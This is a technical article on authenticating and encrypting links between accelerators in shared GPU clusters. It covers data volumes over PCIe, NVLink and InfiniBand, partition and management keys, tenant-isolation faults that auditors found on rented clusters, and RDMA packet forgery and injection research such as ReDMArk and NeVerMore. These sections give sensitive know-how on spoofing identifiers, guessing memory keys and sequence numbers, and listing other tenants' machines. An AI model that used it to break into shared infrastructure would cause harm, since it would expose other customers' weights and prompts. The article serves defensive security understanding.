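# Authentication and encryption of the links between accelerators in shared GPU clusters

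## The links in a shared accelerator cluster and who can reach them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). A large language model usually needs several, so operators put about eight GPUs in a server, connect hundreds or thousands of servers, and rent the capacity to customers, called tenants. The chips constantly exchange the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), users' prompts, and the intermediate results of each calculation. Many of the links between them carry this data unencrypted, so anyone with access to the wire or to a switch on the path can read it. Some links also accept packets without cryptographic proof of who sent them.

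Encryption hides the data on a link, and authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. A laboratory that owns its cluster and trusts everyone on it may manage without either, but in a shared cluster, strangers use the same hardware and the operator has physical access to it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that while a model answers a prompt, the prompt, the answer and the weights are ordinarily all in plaintext in the server's memory and on its links. With enough privilege, the software that manages the server, another tenant or a person in the room can read them.

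### What crosses each link

Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, distinguishes three networks: a front-end network to storage and the internet, a back-end network between servers, and an interconnect between accelerators. Each server also has PCIe, the standard bus that connects the processor to the GPUs and network cards. Software encryption is routine on the front-end network but much less common on the other links, all of which one model can use to answer a single prompt.

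Suppose the model has roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B and runs across eight GPUs in one server. It has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, meaning that 8,192 values represent each token (a word or piece of a word) between layers. Each value takes 16 bits (two bytes). The data volumes derived from these figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

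The server first reads the weights from storage into the processor's memory, then copies them over PCIe to the GPUs. The 70 billion weights take two bytes each, so they total about 140 GB, or 17.5 GB for each of the eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 55 GB/s for unencrypted copies of this kind on an NVIDIA B300 server. At that rate, copying each GPU's share takes about a third of a second. An eavesdropper who records all eight connections during loading has the complete model.

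After the model is loaded, much less data crosses PCIe, but it is easier to interpret. The prompt travels to the GPU as token numbers, along with the commands that start each calculation, and the GPU sends back the chosen tokens. Yin and Wang put the returning tokens at about 512 bytes per step for 128 concurrent requests, or four bytes per request. Anyone who has the model's token table can turn those bytes into text.

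NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and an NVSwitch is a chip that joins many NVLinks so that every GPU can reach every other. The eight GPUs need these links because each holds only a slice of every layer, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the eight partial results and leaves the total, the layer's output, on every GPU. An all-reduce is a collective, meaning an operation that the GPUs carry out jointly.

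Each layer needs two all-reduces, one after its attention block and one after its feed-forward block, and each handles 8,192 values per token. The activations (intermediate results) that one token contributes therefore come to

80 layers × 2 all-reduces × 8,192 values × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes,

or about 2.6 MB. This slightly undercounts the total: *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) adds one more all-reduce at the model's input and a gathering step at its output. It is also the payload and not the traffic on the wire. In a ring all-reduce, where the GPUs pass partial sums around a circle, each of *P* GPUs sends 2(*P* − 1)/*P* times the payload, a formula that *KernelSight-LM* (2026) matches closely to measured data. For eight GPUs the factor is 1.75, so each GPU sends about 4.6 MB per token. A 4,000-token prompt makes that some 18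 GB per GPU. The GPUs wait for these sums before they go on, and *Ladder-residual* (2025) puts the cost at up to 38% of response time for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, even with NVLink. Any delay that encryption adds to this link can therefore show up directly in the response time.

Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, a network from supercomputing, or over RoCE, which carries the same kind of traffic on Ethernet. Both use remote direct memory access (RDMA). A program registers a region of its memory with its network card, gets a key for that region and passes the key to a partner. The partner's card can then read or write the region without involving the processor of the server that holds it. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the operating system, including its protections. On the Cray network described in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing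 and Data Services* (2026), for example, the usual rules for isolating containers (packaged programs that share one operating system) are based on internet addresses and have no effect on RDMA. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked memory key is enough to let one tenant read or corrupt another's data.

Many services send conversations across this network. One group of servers reads prompts and another generates the answers, because reading is limited by arithmetic and generating by memory speed. Reading a prompt produces a KV cache: for every token and layer, a set of "key" and "value" numbers that the model consults each time it writes a new token. With the layout that *NetKV* (2026) gives for Llama 3 70B (eight key-value heads of 128 values each), the cache takes

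2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 values × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that the key-value cache for a 64,000-token context occupies about 21 GB in the closely related Llama 3.1, and all of it may have to cross the network before the answer can begin. Newer models have smaller caches. For 4,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter layout takes 1.3 GB and models of the Kimi K2 type take 0.27 GB, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026), though services tend to use the saving for more requests and longer contexts. The cache is not readable text, but the receiving server can continue the conversation from it, as could anyone else who had both the cache and the model.

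The same cache may also cross PCIe four times, twice in each server. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an older transfer method in which the processor copies the cache from the GPU into ordinary memory, the network card sends it, and the receiving server repeats the steps in reverse. Encrypting only the network would leave all four PCIe crossings in plaintext.

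Training adds gradients, the corrections that a model computes for its own weights. When several copies of a model learn from different examples, they must combine their gradients at each update. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the payload as the number of parameters times the bytes per value, which for the example model is again 140 GB. If the layers are spread over several servers, activations cross the network as well. One 4,096-token sequence produces 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 67 MB, at each handover. Avesani and colleagues stress that the real traffic depends on how engineers divide the work and place it on the machines. The same gradient may cross NVLink in one cluster and InfiniBand in another.

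### How tenants share a cluster

Some operators divide a single server among customers. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes reserving individual GPUs for different customers, each usually in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others. The GPUs may still connect to the same NVSwitches. In its guide to Fabric Manager, the software that configures those switches, NVIDIA (2025) recommends giving tenants only the GPUs and having a separate trusted virtual machine control the switches. An operator can also split one GPU into several instances, but that GPU can then no longer exchange data with others over NVLink. In its *Workload Isolation* guidance, NVIDIA calls hosting several tenants on one server "inherently less secure" than hosting one, and advises against it where operators have the choice.

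Large customers more often rent whole servers on a common network. In "bare metal" rentals, the tenant runs the operating system and has full administrator rights, including over the network card. InfiniBand's designers had in mind many users inside one trusted organisation, and Oracle's engineers found this hard to reconcile with giving tenants such rights. A tenant who has them can send management traffic, impersonate other hardware or flood the network. Operators respond by setting up partitions, which are groups of ports that the switches and cards allow to communicate only with one another. Where NVLink extends across several servers in a rack, tenants need to be separated there too, and NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes an option that assigns each NVLink to only one tenant.

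Tenants also use the same server one after another. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and return every device's firmware to a known good state between customers. The firmware is easy to miss. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* describes Cloudborne, an attack the security company demonstrated in 2019. A tenant altered the firmware of the management controller, a small computer that can restart and configure the server, and the change could survive into the next customer's lease. Network cards now pose the same problem. Many contain a complete computer with its own operating system, and Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that reinstalling the server's software leaves that computer unchanged. A customer who tampered with the card could therefore read later customers' traffic.

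### What a secure link guarantees

Security engineers distinguish four properties, and a link can have one without another. *Confidentiality* means that outsiders cannot learn the contents of the traffic. It fails when someone records a model's weights as they cross PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by eavesdropping on memory and PCIe buses.

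*Integrity* means that the receiver detects any change to a message. Without it, a compromised NVSwitch could alter a few values during an all-reduce, and every GPU in the group would continue with the wrong sum. Ordinary checksums catch accidental errors but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker who changes the data can also recompute the checksum.

*Authenticity* means that a message comes from the party it names. Suppose an attacker on the back-end network learns a victim's memory address and key, then sends an RDMA write that claims to come from the victim's partner. The attacker has created a new packet without altering anyone's message. The victim's network card will carry out the write if it checks only the numbers in the packet.

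*Freshness* means that a message is not an old one sent again. An attacker could record an encrypted gradient at one training step and replay it a hundred steps later, even without being able to read it. Because the copy is identical to the original, it passes the checks for changes and for the sender's identity, and the GPUs add a stale correction to the model. Authenticated encryption, usually with the AES-GCM algorithm, can supply all four properties, but it provides freshness only if the two ends also keep count of their messages.

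Encrypting links cannot protect availability against an attacker who controls the server. Gu and colleagues note that such an attacker can always stop the work.

### Who can reach a link

*Another tenant* starts with the least access. If the operator has configured a shared network correctly, this attacker can send packets but normally can't see those between other customers' machines, because switches deliver traffic only to its destination. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 rented clusters from 25 providers in 2026 and found some where a tenant could list other customers' machines over InfiniBand. In *Too Close to the Metal*, Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026) also report reaching the InfiniBand network and the server's own management controller from paid leases. Reaching the controller gives a tenant access closer to an operator's.

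NVLink exposes less to a neighbouring tenant. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) rented two virtual machines on Google's cloud whose GPUs shared an otherwise unused NVLink. From one machine they could see how much data the other was moving, but not its contents. They tested two early generations of NVLink without NVSwitch, so the result may not apply to current servers.

*The operator's host software* includes the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and can ordinarily read all their memory. The attacker might be a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems. Gu and colleagues explain that in a GPU's normal mode, administrators on the host can read and change the GPU's memory through PCIe, so this attacker can get the same data without tapping NVLink. Bare metal reduces this exposure because the tenant runs the operating system, but the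 operator still runs the management controller and often the computer inside the network card.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a temporary key and isolates it from the host software, so the hypervisor, administrators and attached devices cannot read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV. The hardware also supports attestation, a signed statement of what is running that a remote customer can check. This protection covers only the processor and its memory. A GPU must hold data in plaintext to compute with it and cannot read the encrypted memory directly, so the data has to pass through a shared buffer and over PCIe, where it needs separate encryption. NVIDIA GPUs since the Hopper generation have a confidential computing mode for this purpose. Yin and Wang found that even with this mode on, the host software on a B300 server still sets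 the routes through the NVSwitches, and the tenant cannot verify them.

*A compromised switch or network card* is on the path itself, so it can copy, change, drop or forge plaintext packets without either end detecting it. A network card is also a PCIe device that can request access to processor memory and sometimes GPU memory. A hardware filter called the IOMMU limits which addresses the card can access, if configured properly.

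*A person with physical access* may be a technician, a visitor to a shared building or someone in the supply chain. This attacker can tap a network cable or fit an interposer, which is hardware that sits between a device and its socket and records or alters the signals. Inside a server, NVLink runs through the board that holds the GPUs, so it is harder to attack than a cable. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand PCIe tapping, but not an attacker who opens a chip package to probe the connections inside.

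The table assumes plaintext links and GPUs in their normal mode.

| Attacker position | PCIe | NVLink | InfiniBand or RoCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | No direct reach; needs a break-out to the host or an implant from an earlier lease | Traffic volume at most, on some shared links | Can send packets; reaches other tenants if partitions fail |
| Operator's host software | Can read and alter | Sets the routes; can read the same data in GPU memory | Can read and alter data in host memory before it is sent or after it arrives |
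| Compromised switch or network card | A PCIe switch can read and alter what passes; a network card can request memory access | An NVSwitch can read and alter what passes | Can read, alter and forge |
| Person with physical access | Can read and possibly alter with an interposer | Possible in principle; harder inside a server | Can read from a tapped cable; can alter with a device in the path |

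## Keeping tenants apart with partitions and access keys

Operators of shared clusters mostly keep tenants apart by configuration. A central program configures the switches and network cards with a list of which machines may communicate, and the hardware drops all other traffic. Encryption instead relies on a secret that only the two endpoints hold, so it can protect data even when a switch is misconfigured or controlled by an attacker.

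Suppose two tenants rent servers on the same InfiniBand network. A partition stops one tenant's servers from sending packets to the other's. But both tenants' packets cross the same switches in plaintext, so a technician who taps a cable between switches can read them.

### How InfiniBand partitions work

A program called the subnet manager controls each InfiniBand network. It discovers the switches and network cards, gives each port an address, writes the routes into the switches and keeps checking for changes. It also assigns ports to partitions, and servers cannot choose their own.

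Almost every packet carries a 16-bit partition key in its header. The lower 15 bits hold the partition's number, and the top bit shows whether the port is a full member (1) or a limited member (0). According to the InfiniBand security guide from NVIDIA, a packet passes only if the numbers match and at least one of the two ends is a full member. For partition number 5, the rule works as follows:

| Sender's key | Receiver's key | Result |
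|---|---|---|
| 0x8005 (full) | 0x8005 (full) | Accepted |
| 0x8005 (full) | 0x0005 (limited) | Accepted |
| 0x0005 (limited) | 0x0005 (limited) | Dropped, because neither is a full member |
| 0x8005 (full) | 0x8006 (full) | Dropped, because the partitions differ |

Limited membership matters most in the default partition, which includes every port so that the subnet manager can reach every device. Limited members have the key 0x7FFF and full members have 0xFFFF. If the manager is the only full member, servers can exchange packets with it but not with each other. If the operator leaves the servers as full members too, they can all reach each other through the default partition, no matter how the operator has set up the tenants' own partitions.

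The network card makes the first check. It holds a table of the keys that its port may use, and a program on the server can only pick an entry from that table. The neighbouring switch can hold a matching table for the port if the operator has turned on enforcement there. On its own clusters, Oracle has the switches check packets arriving from a server and those leaving towards one. A mismatch also triggers an alert to the subnet manager. The switch's check is more useful against a tenant with administrator rights, because that tenant has some control over the card but none over the switch.

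Partition checks do not apply to subnet management packets, which carry the commands that configure the network. To protect against unauthorized commands, the subnet manager writes a 64-bit management key into each device, which then rejects configuration commands that lack it.

### Keys that travel in the open

NVIDIA's guide describes all these keys as access tokens and states that they play no part in cryptographic operations. A management key is sent in full with each request, like a password, and does not show whether someone has altered the message. A cryptographic authentication code lets the receiver confirm that the sender knows a secret without the secret being sent, and it also detects alterations because it depends on the message's contents.

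The difference matters little against an attacker who can only guess, because trying every 64-bit key at a million attempts per second would take about 585,000 years. But an attacker who records a single management packet, from a tapped cable or a compromised switch, can copy the key and attach it to their own commands.

The partition key has only 32,768 possible values and appears in ordinary traffic, so keeping it secret provides little protection. A tenant who learns a neighbour's key still cannot use it, because the switch port rejects packets that carry it. But an attacker who inserts packets further inside the network bypasses that port. The remaining checks compare the key with the victim's own table, so a copied key passes them. The keys that protect memory in RDMA are the same kind of copyable token.

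Some settings weaken the management key further. At the lowest protection level, a device includes its management key when it replies to a request for its port information. At the next level, the device hides the key but still answers other read requests from anyone. Only the top two levels require the key for every command.

The guide also describes a "lease period" meant for recovery after a subnet manager fails. When a device receives a wrong key, it alerts the manager and waits. If the manager doesn't respond before the period ends, the device drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An attacker who could keep the manager offline long enough might exploit this. Operators can make the protection permanent by setting the period to zero.

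NVIDIA has not described the keys consistently. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* agrees with the guide that they do not encrypt data. But NVIDIA wrote in its 2026 announcement of automated security profiles for InfiniBand that partitions leave tenants "cryptographically and logically separated". Only "logically" is accurate, because the announcement describes the same partition keys and management keys as the guide, and neither kind encrypts or authenticates the contents of a packet.

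### A tenant with root access

This design is hard to secure when tenants rent bare-metal servers, because they have root access (full administrator rights). Oracle faced this problem when it added InfiniBand for its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Its earlier clusters used RoCE, where a switch port blocks a server from the back-end network until the server authenticates itself. This check does not authenticate each later packet, but the systems that run it are on a separate network. InfiniBand has no equivalent check, and its subnet manager has to communicate with the cards over the network that the tenants use.

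A tenant might try to replace the card's firmware with a version that ignores partitions. Oracle's cards install only firmware with a valid signature, and the switch would still check the packets if that protection failed.

A more promising attack is to change the card's identity. The subnet manager assigns partitions by a 64-bit hardware identifier called a GUID. Oracle's engineers found that a tenant with root access to the card can change its GUID, although NVIDIA's *Multilayered Security* post describes GUIDs as hard-coded and spoofing as "nearly impossible". NVIDIA's guide also warns operators not to trust the GUID that an untrusted card reports. A tenant who copied a victim's GUID might join the victim's partition. If the manager detected the duplicate, it would by default cut off both cards, still taking the victim offline.

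Oracle counters copied GUIDs with a fixed topology file. For every link, the file lists the switch and port, the GUID and port expected at the other end, the type of device and whether the link should be active. Oracle collects the GUIDs in the factory while it tests the assembled racks. If someone copies a GUID, it appears at the wrong switch port, and the manager disables that port but leaves the victim's port active. Operators have to update the file after every repair or replacement. The check only compares reported values, so someone who replaced the device at the correct port and copied the old GUID to the new one would still pass.

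The tenant could also pose as the subnet manager. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand deployments use one management key for the whole network, so a leak from any device exposes every device. Oracle gives each switch and card its own key and replaces the keys daily, so a stolen key works on only one device, for about a day at most. Oracle also runs its subnet manager at the highest priority and requires an additional key before another manager can take over.

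These keys might not help while the manager is down, so Oracle also sets the card's firmware to block the server from sending any subnet management packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before handing the server to a customer, and root access is not enough to change it.

Servers still need to send some other management packets, for example to look up routes. A tenant could flood the manager with them or use them to map the network. Oracle limits the rate of these packets, overall and per server, and requires another key for sensitive requests, such as those for lists of GUIDs.

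This description of the design comes from Oracle and includes no outside test results. The logic is sound against a tenant with root access, because every control is in a switch, the manager or firmware that the tenant cannot alter. The controls do much less against someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch.

Partitions and access keys also depend on the management software. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* covers its Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which includes the subnet manager. The runbook tells operators of multi-tenant sites to turn on limited membership by default, a separate management key for each port and one of the full protection levels. It lists the default administrator password as 123456 and the minimum length for a replacement as four characters.

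It also suggests building the 64-bit key for manager handovers from four outputs of the Linux shell's random-number variable. Each output has only 15 bits, so the key has at most 60 random bits, which is still far too many to guess over a network. But the shell's generator was never meant for secrets, and an attacker who could predict its outputs would not need to try every possible key.

Anyone who gains control of UFM can rewrite the partitions. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) describes a flaw in the web interface of UFM Enterprise, published in August 2026 and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A logged-in user could send crafted requests to gain higher privileges and possibly run code.

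NVIDIA concedes that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. Its 2026 profiles are meant to make these features easier to set up. An administrator picks one of three profiles, and UFM applies the settings in minutes. "General" is for a single tenant, and "Bare Metal Cloud" sets up partitions. "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds full management-key protection, a list of permitted GUIDs and rate limits. A separate tool checks the configuration and suggests repairs.

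Even the strictest profile, as NVIDIA describes it, includes neither the fixed topology file nor the firmware block that Oracle uses. A list of permitted GUIDs alone would not stop a tenant from copying one of them.

### What testers found on rented clusters

The best public evidence on how providers configure these keys comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 rented clusters between April and July 2026 for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. They looked for known weaknesses and configuration mistakes rather than new attacks, and describe two InfiniBand cases in detail.

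In one case, the provider had given the tenant its own partition, with the key 0xa601, but had left the default partition active with the key 0xffff. The top bit of that key is 1, so the tenant's servers were full members of a partition meant for the whole network. The testers ran `saquery`, a standard tool that queries the subnet manager's directory, and saw 532 hostnames and endpoints. The names revealed other customers and internal partitions. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the key that protects the directory.

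Deleting the default key is stricter than Oracle's approach, which keeps every server in the default partition as a limited member. A limited member can still reach the manager, so Oracle has to protect the directory separately.

This case appears to predate the 2026 round. According to the same article, a provider twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published sentence about visible endpoints. The article dates that test to November 2025, and the provider said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year.

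In the other case, the provider had set no management key because, it said, it had rushed to deliver the machines before it finished commissioning the cluster. The tenant's four servers could not reach each other with InfiniBand's version of a ping, yet the testers could list 80 machines on the network. Nanos and colleagues blame a faulty partition setup in which the servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one.

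The article gives the keys as 0x7001 and 0x7fff, which suggest another explanation for the failed pings. Both have a top bit of 0, which indicates limited membership, and limited members cannot communicate with each other. However, some tools leave out the membership bit when they print a key, so these may have been full-membership keys. In either case, partitions alone would not have hidden those 80 machines from listing tools such as `ibnetdiscover`. These tools send subnet management packets, which are exempt from partition checks, and without a management key nothing stopped the devices from answering.

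The InfiniBand faults exposed the names of machines and customers and the layout of the network. This metadata can be sensitive because it shows an attacker who the other tenants are and where to find them. Nanos and colleagues do not report reading anyone's weights, prompts or gradients over InfiniBand, but they stopped at the listing in the 532-endpoint case, so the result does not show that the data was safe. Full membership of a common partition would have let the tenant send packets to other customers' machines, which is a first step towards attacking their memory.

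The testers did read other tenants' data, but through faults in Kubernetes, the software that schedules containers across servers. One provider ran several customers on shared servers with software more than two years out of date and management ports open to the internet. The testers used these weaknesses to run code in a second tenant's environment, which they owned for the test. A company that sells access to AI models was using the same infrastructure, so its users' prompts were also at risk. Encrypting the links would not have prevented this, because the attacker's code would run on the machine where the data is decrypted.

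Network cards with a built-in computer raise a similar problem on Ethernet. Providers often use that computer to keep tenants separate, but the default mode of NVIDIA's BlueField cards trusts the server's administrator, who in a bare-metal rental is the tenant. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server with an open path from the tenant's side to the card's computer.

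The article does not report how many of the 32 clusters had wrong InfiniBand keys, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the fault is. It does show that commercial providers made these mistakes and that a tenant could find them with ordinary diagnostic tools. The testers report that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let them verify it.

### Dividing the GPUs on NVLink

Like InfiniBand partitions, NVLink partitions use tables in hardware to separate tenants. GPUs on NVLink read and write each other's memory through the NVSwitches. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its guide to partitions on GB200 racks that the control software sets routes and assigns memory addresses to keep these operations inside a partition. Each GPU belongs to one partition at a time. Partitioning adds no encryption.

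On servers with eight GPUs, Fabric Manager can run in its own trusted virtual machine, the service virtual machine. Before a tenant's virtual machine starts, the host software directs Fabric Manager to activate a group of GPUs, and the switches then block access to GPUs outside it. On B200 and B300 servers, a second program, the NVLink subnet manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand software, writes the switches' routing tables.

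On H100 and later servers, the tenant's GPUs also send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager. The GPUs need this channel to receive their link settings and to adjust the switches for some collective operations. Because Fabric Manager is also the software that separates the tenants, a flaw in how it handles these packets would be serious.

A GB200 rack connects up to 72 GPUs, and its control software runs on one of the switches. By default the rack starts with a single partition in which all the GPUs can share memory. Unless an operator changes this, tenants have no separation on NVLink. The safer setting blocks communication between GPUs until an administrator creates partitions.

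In NVIDIA's example of splitting a rack in two, the administrator logs in to the lead switch, deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and assigns 36 GPUs to each, one at a time. The GPUs then need a reset before they report the right partition. The administrator can define membership by a GPU's position, so that a replacement GPU joins the partition of the slot it goes into, or by its built-in identifier, so that a GPU keeps its partition if it moves elsewhere in the rack.

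NVIDIA warns that NVLink partitions do not separate tenants on other networks or in storage. It also advises operators to check whether they need partitions, since the job scheduler and NVIDIA's software controls on memory sharing between servers are often enough. That advice may suit teams within one company, but it is weaker for tenants who distrust each other, because without partitions their separation depends on more software that a tenant might attack.

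An attacker who takes over the control software can redraw the partitions and put two tenants' GPUs in the same one. Sharing a partition does not by itself give the tenants access to each other's memory, because the GPUs must also map each other's addresses, but it removes the barrier that separate partitions provide. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33179* (2026) describes a relevant flaw in NVOS, the operating system on the rack's NVLink switches, that could let a user with few privileges run an unauthorised command and gain more privileges. The February 2026 entry rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10.

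Changing a partition disrupts running jobs, so a victim might notice an attack made during a job, but would get no such warning if the partition were changed before the lease began. For older servers, NVIDIA supplies an audit tool that reads the switches' routing tables and shows which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA recommends running the tool whenever the operator activates or removes a partition, but the tool does not support B200 or B300 servers.

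A crash of the service virtual machine is less dangerous than a takeover. The switches keep their tables, so existing partitions continue to work. But the operator cannot create or remove partitions until the machine restarts, so a departing tenant's partition may stay in place longer than intended.

A tenant often has to be isolated on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink at once, but each has its own control software, which doesn't coordinate with the others. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026) says that changes take effect at different speeds, which can briefly leave isolation incomplete. Netris sells software to coordinate these changes and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. If an operator moves a server from one customer to another and the NVLink update finishes first, the new customer may briefly have a server that still belongs to the previous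 customer's InfiniBand partition.

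## Forging and reading packets on an unauthenticated network

A partition determines which machines can send packets to a server. Once an RDMA packet arrives, the server's network card alone accepts or rejects it, based entirely on numbers in the packet, which normally cross the network in plaintext. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA still has no built-in encryption.

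### How a network card checks an RDMA packet

Two programs that communicate over RDMA each get a queue pair from their network card, one queue for sending and one for receiving. A 24-bit queue pair number identifies the connection inside the card.

Suppose server A writes part of a gradient into the memory of server B over RoCE. The packet begins with ordinary Ethernet and internet headers. Next come the number of B's queue pair, a 24-bit sequence number, the memory address, the length of the data and the memory key. The data and two checksums follow. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, in *NeVerMore*, a 2022 security study from ETH Zurich, give the order in which B's card checks these fields:

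1. The checksums must match the packet's contents.
2. The card must have an open connection with this queue pair number and this sender's network address.
3. The sequence number must match the card's own counter for the connection.
4. For a direct read or write, the memory key must give this connection access to the memory it asks for.

*Bedrock*, a 2022 paper on RDMA defences by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, says that the address must also fall inside the region that the key covers. If the packet passes, the card writes the data into memory. Otherwise, it drops the packet. The card doesn't notify B's program in either case.

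B's program got the memory key when it registered the region, then passed the key to A. A program can also restrict a region to a *protection domain*, a group of connections with the same access rights, but this only helps if the program puts different clients in different groups.

Some RDMA traffic consists of datagrams, single messages sent without a connection. A datagram can only deliver data to a buffer that the receiver has prepared, and cannot read or write remote memory directly. It carries a 32-bit queue key, which must match the key set on the receiving queue pair. Like the memory key, the queue key travels in plaintext.

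Packets sent over a connection omit the sender's queue pair number. Each connection has exactly two ends, so the receiving card stores the other end's number when the connection opens and never checks it again. The card can therefore check which machine a packet claims to come from, but not which program on that machine sent it.

### Why a checksum does not authenticate

A toy checksum might add up the bytes of a message. For the bytes 10, 20 and 30, the sender attaches 60. If noise on the cable turns the 20 into 21, the receiver computes 61 instead of 60 and discards the message. An attacker who changes the 20 to 90 can also replace the 60 with 130, and the receiver accepts the message.

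RDMA's own checksum, the ICRC, uses a better formula with a 32-bit result, so it misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases. But the formula and its starting value are public, so an attacker can compute the correct checksum for any forged packet.

*AEG* (2026) describes a framework for running AI models directly on accelerator hardware, and acknowledges and accepts this weakness. The framework's network layer uses a 32-bit checksum to detect accidental corruption but has no cryptographic authentication, which would add computation or delay and require key management. Xing and colleagues, who switched off RoCE's ICRC in their tests, learned from NVIDIA that some card makers consider it redundant because Ethernet has its own checksum.

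Sequence numbers don't prevent replays either. They put packets in order and reveal losses, but they are only 24 bits long, so they repeat after 16.8 million packets. A 400 Gb/s link carrying 4,096-byte packets sends about 12 million per second, so a single connection at full speed would use every number in 1.4 seconds. An attacker who recorded a packet could wait for its number to repeat and then resend it. If the connection and the memory key were still valid, the card could not distinguish the copy from a new packet.

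An attacker on the path can read all these values instead of guessing them. In *sRDMA*, a 2020 proposal for encrypting RDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warn that such an attacker can run their own code on the victim's machine by altering data bound for a memory page that holds program code.

### ReDMArk: guessing the values from outside

In 2007, the internet standards document *RFC 5042* (Pinkerton and Deleganes) already listed spoofing, tampering and disclosure among the threats to RDMA over internet protocols. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested what an attacker could do on real network cards, including without seeing any of the victim's traffic.

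The researchers considered four attackers. The first has an ordinary account on another machine and can open RDMA connections but not fabricate packets. The second has administrator rights on such a machine and can send packets with any contents, including a false sender address. The third controls part of the network. The fourth has already placed malware on the victim's machine and uses RDMA to copy data out, which leaves no trace in the processor's logs.

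An attacker who cannot see the traffic has to work out the queue pair number, sequence number, memory key and address. Xing and colleagues summarise what ReDMArk found about each:

| Value | Weakness in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Queue pair number | The cards counted upwards, so a user who got number *n* could infer that lower numbers were valid |
| Memory key | Broadcom cards added 256 for each new key; other weaknesses included a fixed starting value and one generator for all protection domains |
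| Memory address | The operating system's usual randomisation of addresses did not cover RDMA memory |
| Sequence number | Many open-source programs always started at the same number; trying all 16.8 million took 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 on Broadcom cards |

The finding on memory keys has independent support. Slides from a 2019 USENIX workshop show predictable keys on three generations of Mellanox cards, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5. (NVIDIA has since bought Mellanox.)

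An attacker with these values and administrator rights on another machine could impersonate the victim's partner and inject packets into the connection. A forged write could change any memory that the real partner was allowed to change. An invalid packet, such as a write on a read-only connection, could put the queue pair into an error state and break the connection.

Forged *reads* are less useful to an outsider because the receiving card sends its responses, including any data read, to the victim's partner it has on record. Taranov and colleagues confirm that their later injection tool never received any acknowledgements.

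ReDMArk's attack on memory access avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't impersonate anyone. The attacker opens a legitimate connection to a server that the victim also uses and presents the victim's memory key, and the server replies over the attacker's own connection. An ordinary account is enough if the server's software puts all clients in one protection domain, as ReDMArk found in many open-source systems. Xing and colleagues later examined 13 public RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows, which can limit a region to a single connection.

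Other attacks only denied service. When one or two machines flooded a card with requests, other clients' read throughput fell by a factor of eight to ten. An attacker could also use up the available queue pairs, of which the Broadcom cards supported 32,707 and the Mellanox cards 261,359.

### NeVerMore: injection from an ordinary account

ReDMArk's injection tool needed administrator rights, because operating systems stop ordinary users from fabricating packets. A year later, Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into any connection on the same network card, including the kernel's connections.

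The attack combined two weaknesses. None of the tested cards stopped a user from setting up a queue pair with the same destination as another user's existing connection. Packets also omit the sender's queue pair number, so the remote card could not distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's.

Queue pair numbers were still easy to guess. The team tested 31 cards of five models from Mellanox and Broadcom, and every model assigned the numbers in ascending order from a fixed, low value after a restart. On a 25 Gb/s Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx, the tool tried every sequence number in 1.6 seconds, sending about ten million packets per second. After a complete pass, the sequence counter returns to its starting value, so the victim's connection can continue normally.

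The attacker had to share a physical card with the victim, without the virtualisation features that give each user a separate virtual card. A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share a card with other customers. The attack matters more where an operator runs several customers' containers on one server, as one provider in the 2026 SemiAnalysis tests did.

Injecting packets from another machine still required administrator rights. It worked on InfiniBand as well as RoCE. Taranov and colleagues changed an InfiniBand port's address from the server, although many people believed that only the subnet manager could assign it. The manager corrected the address after a few seconds, but the injection had already begun.

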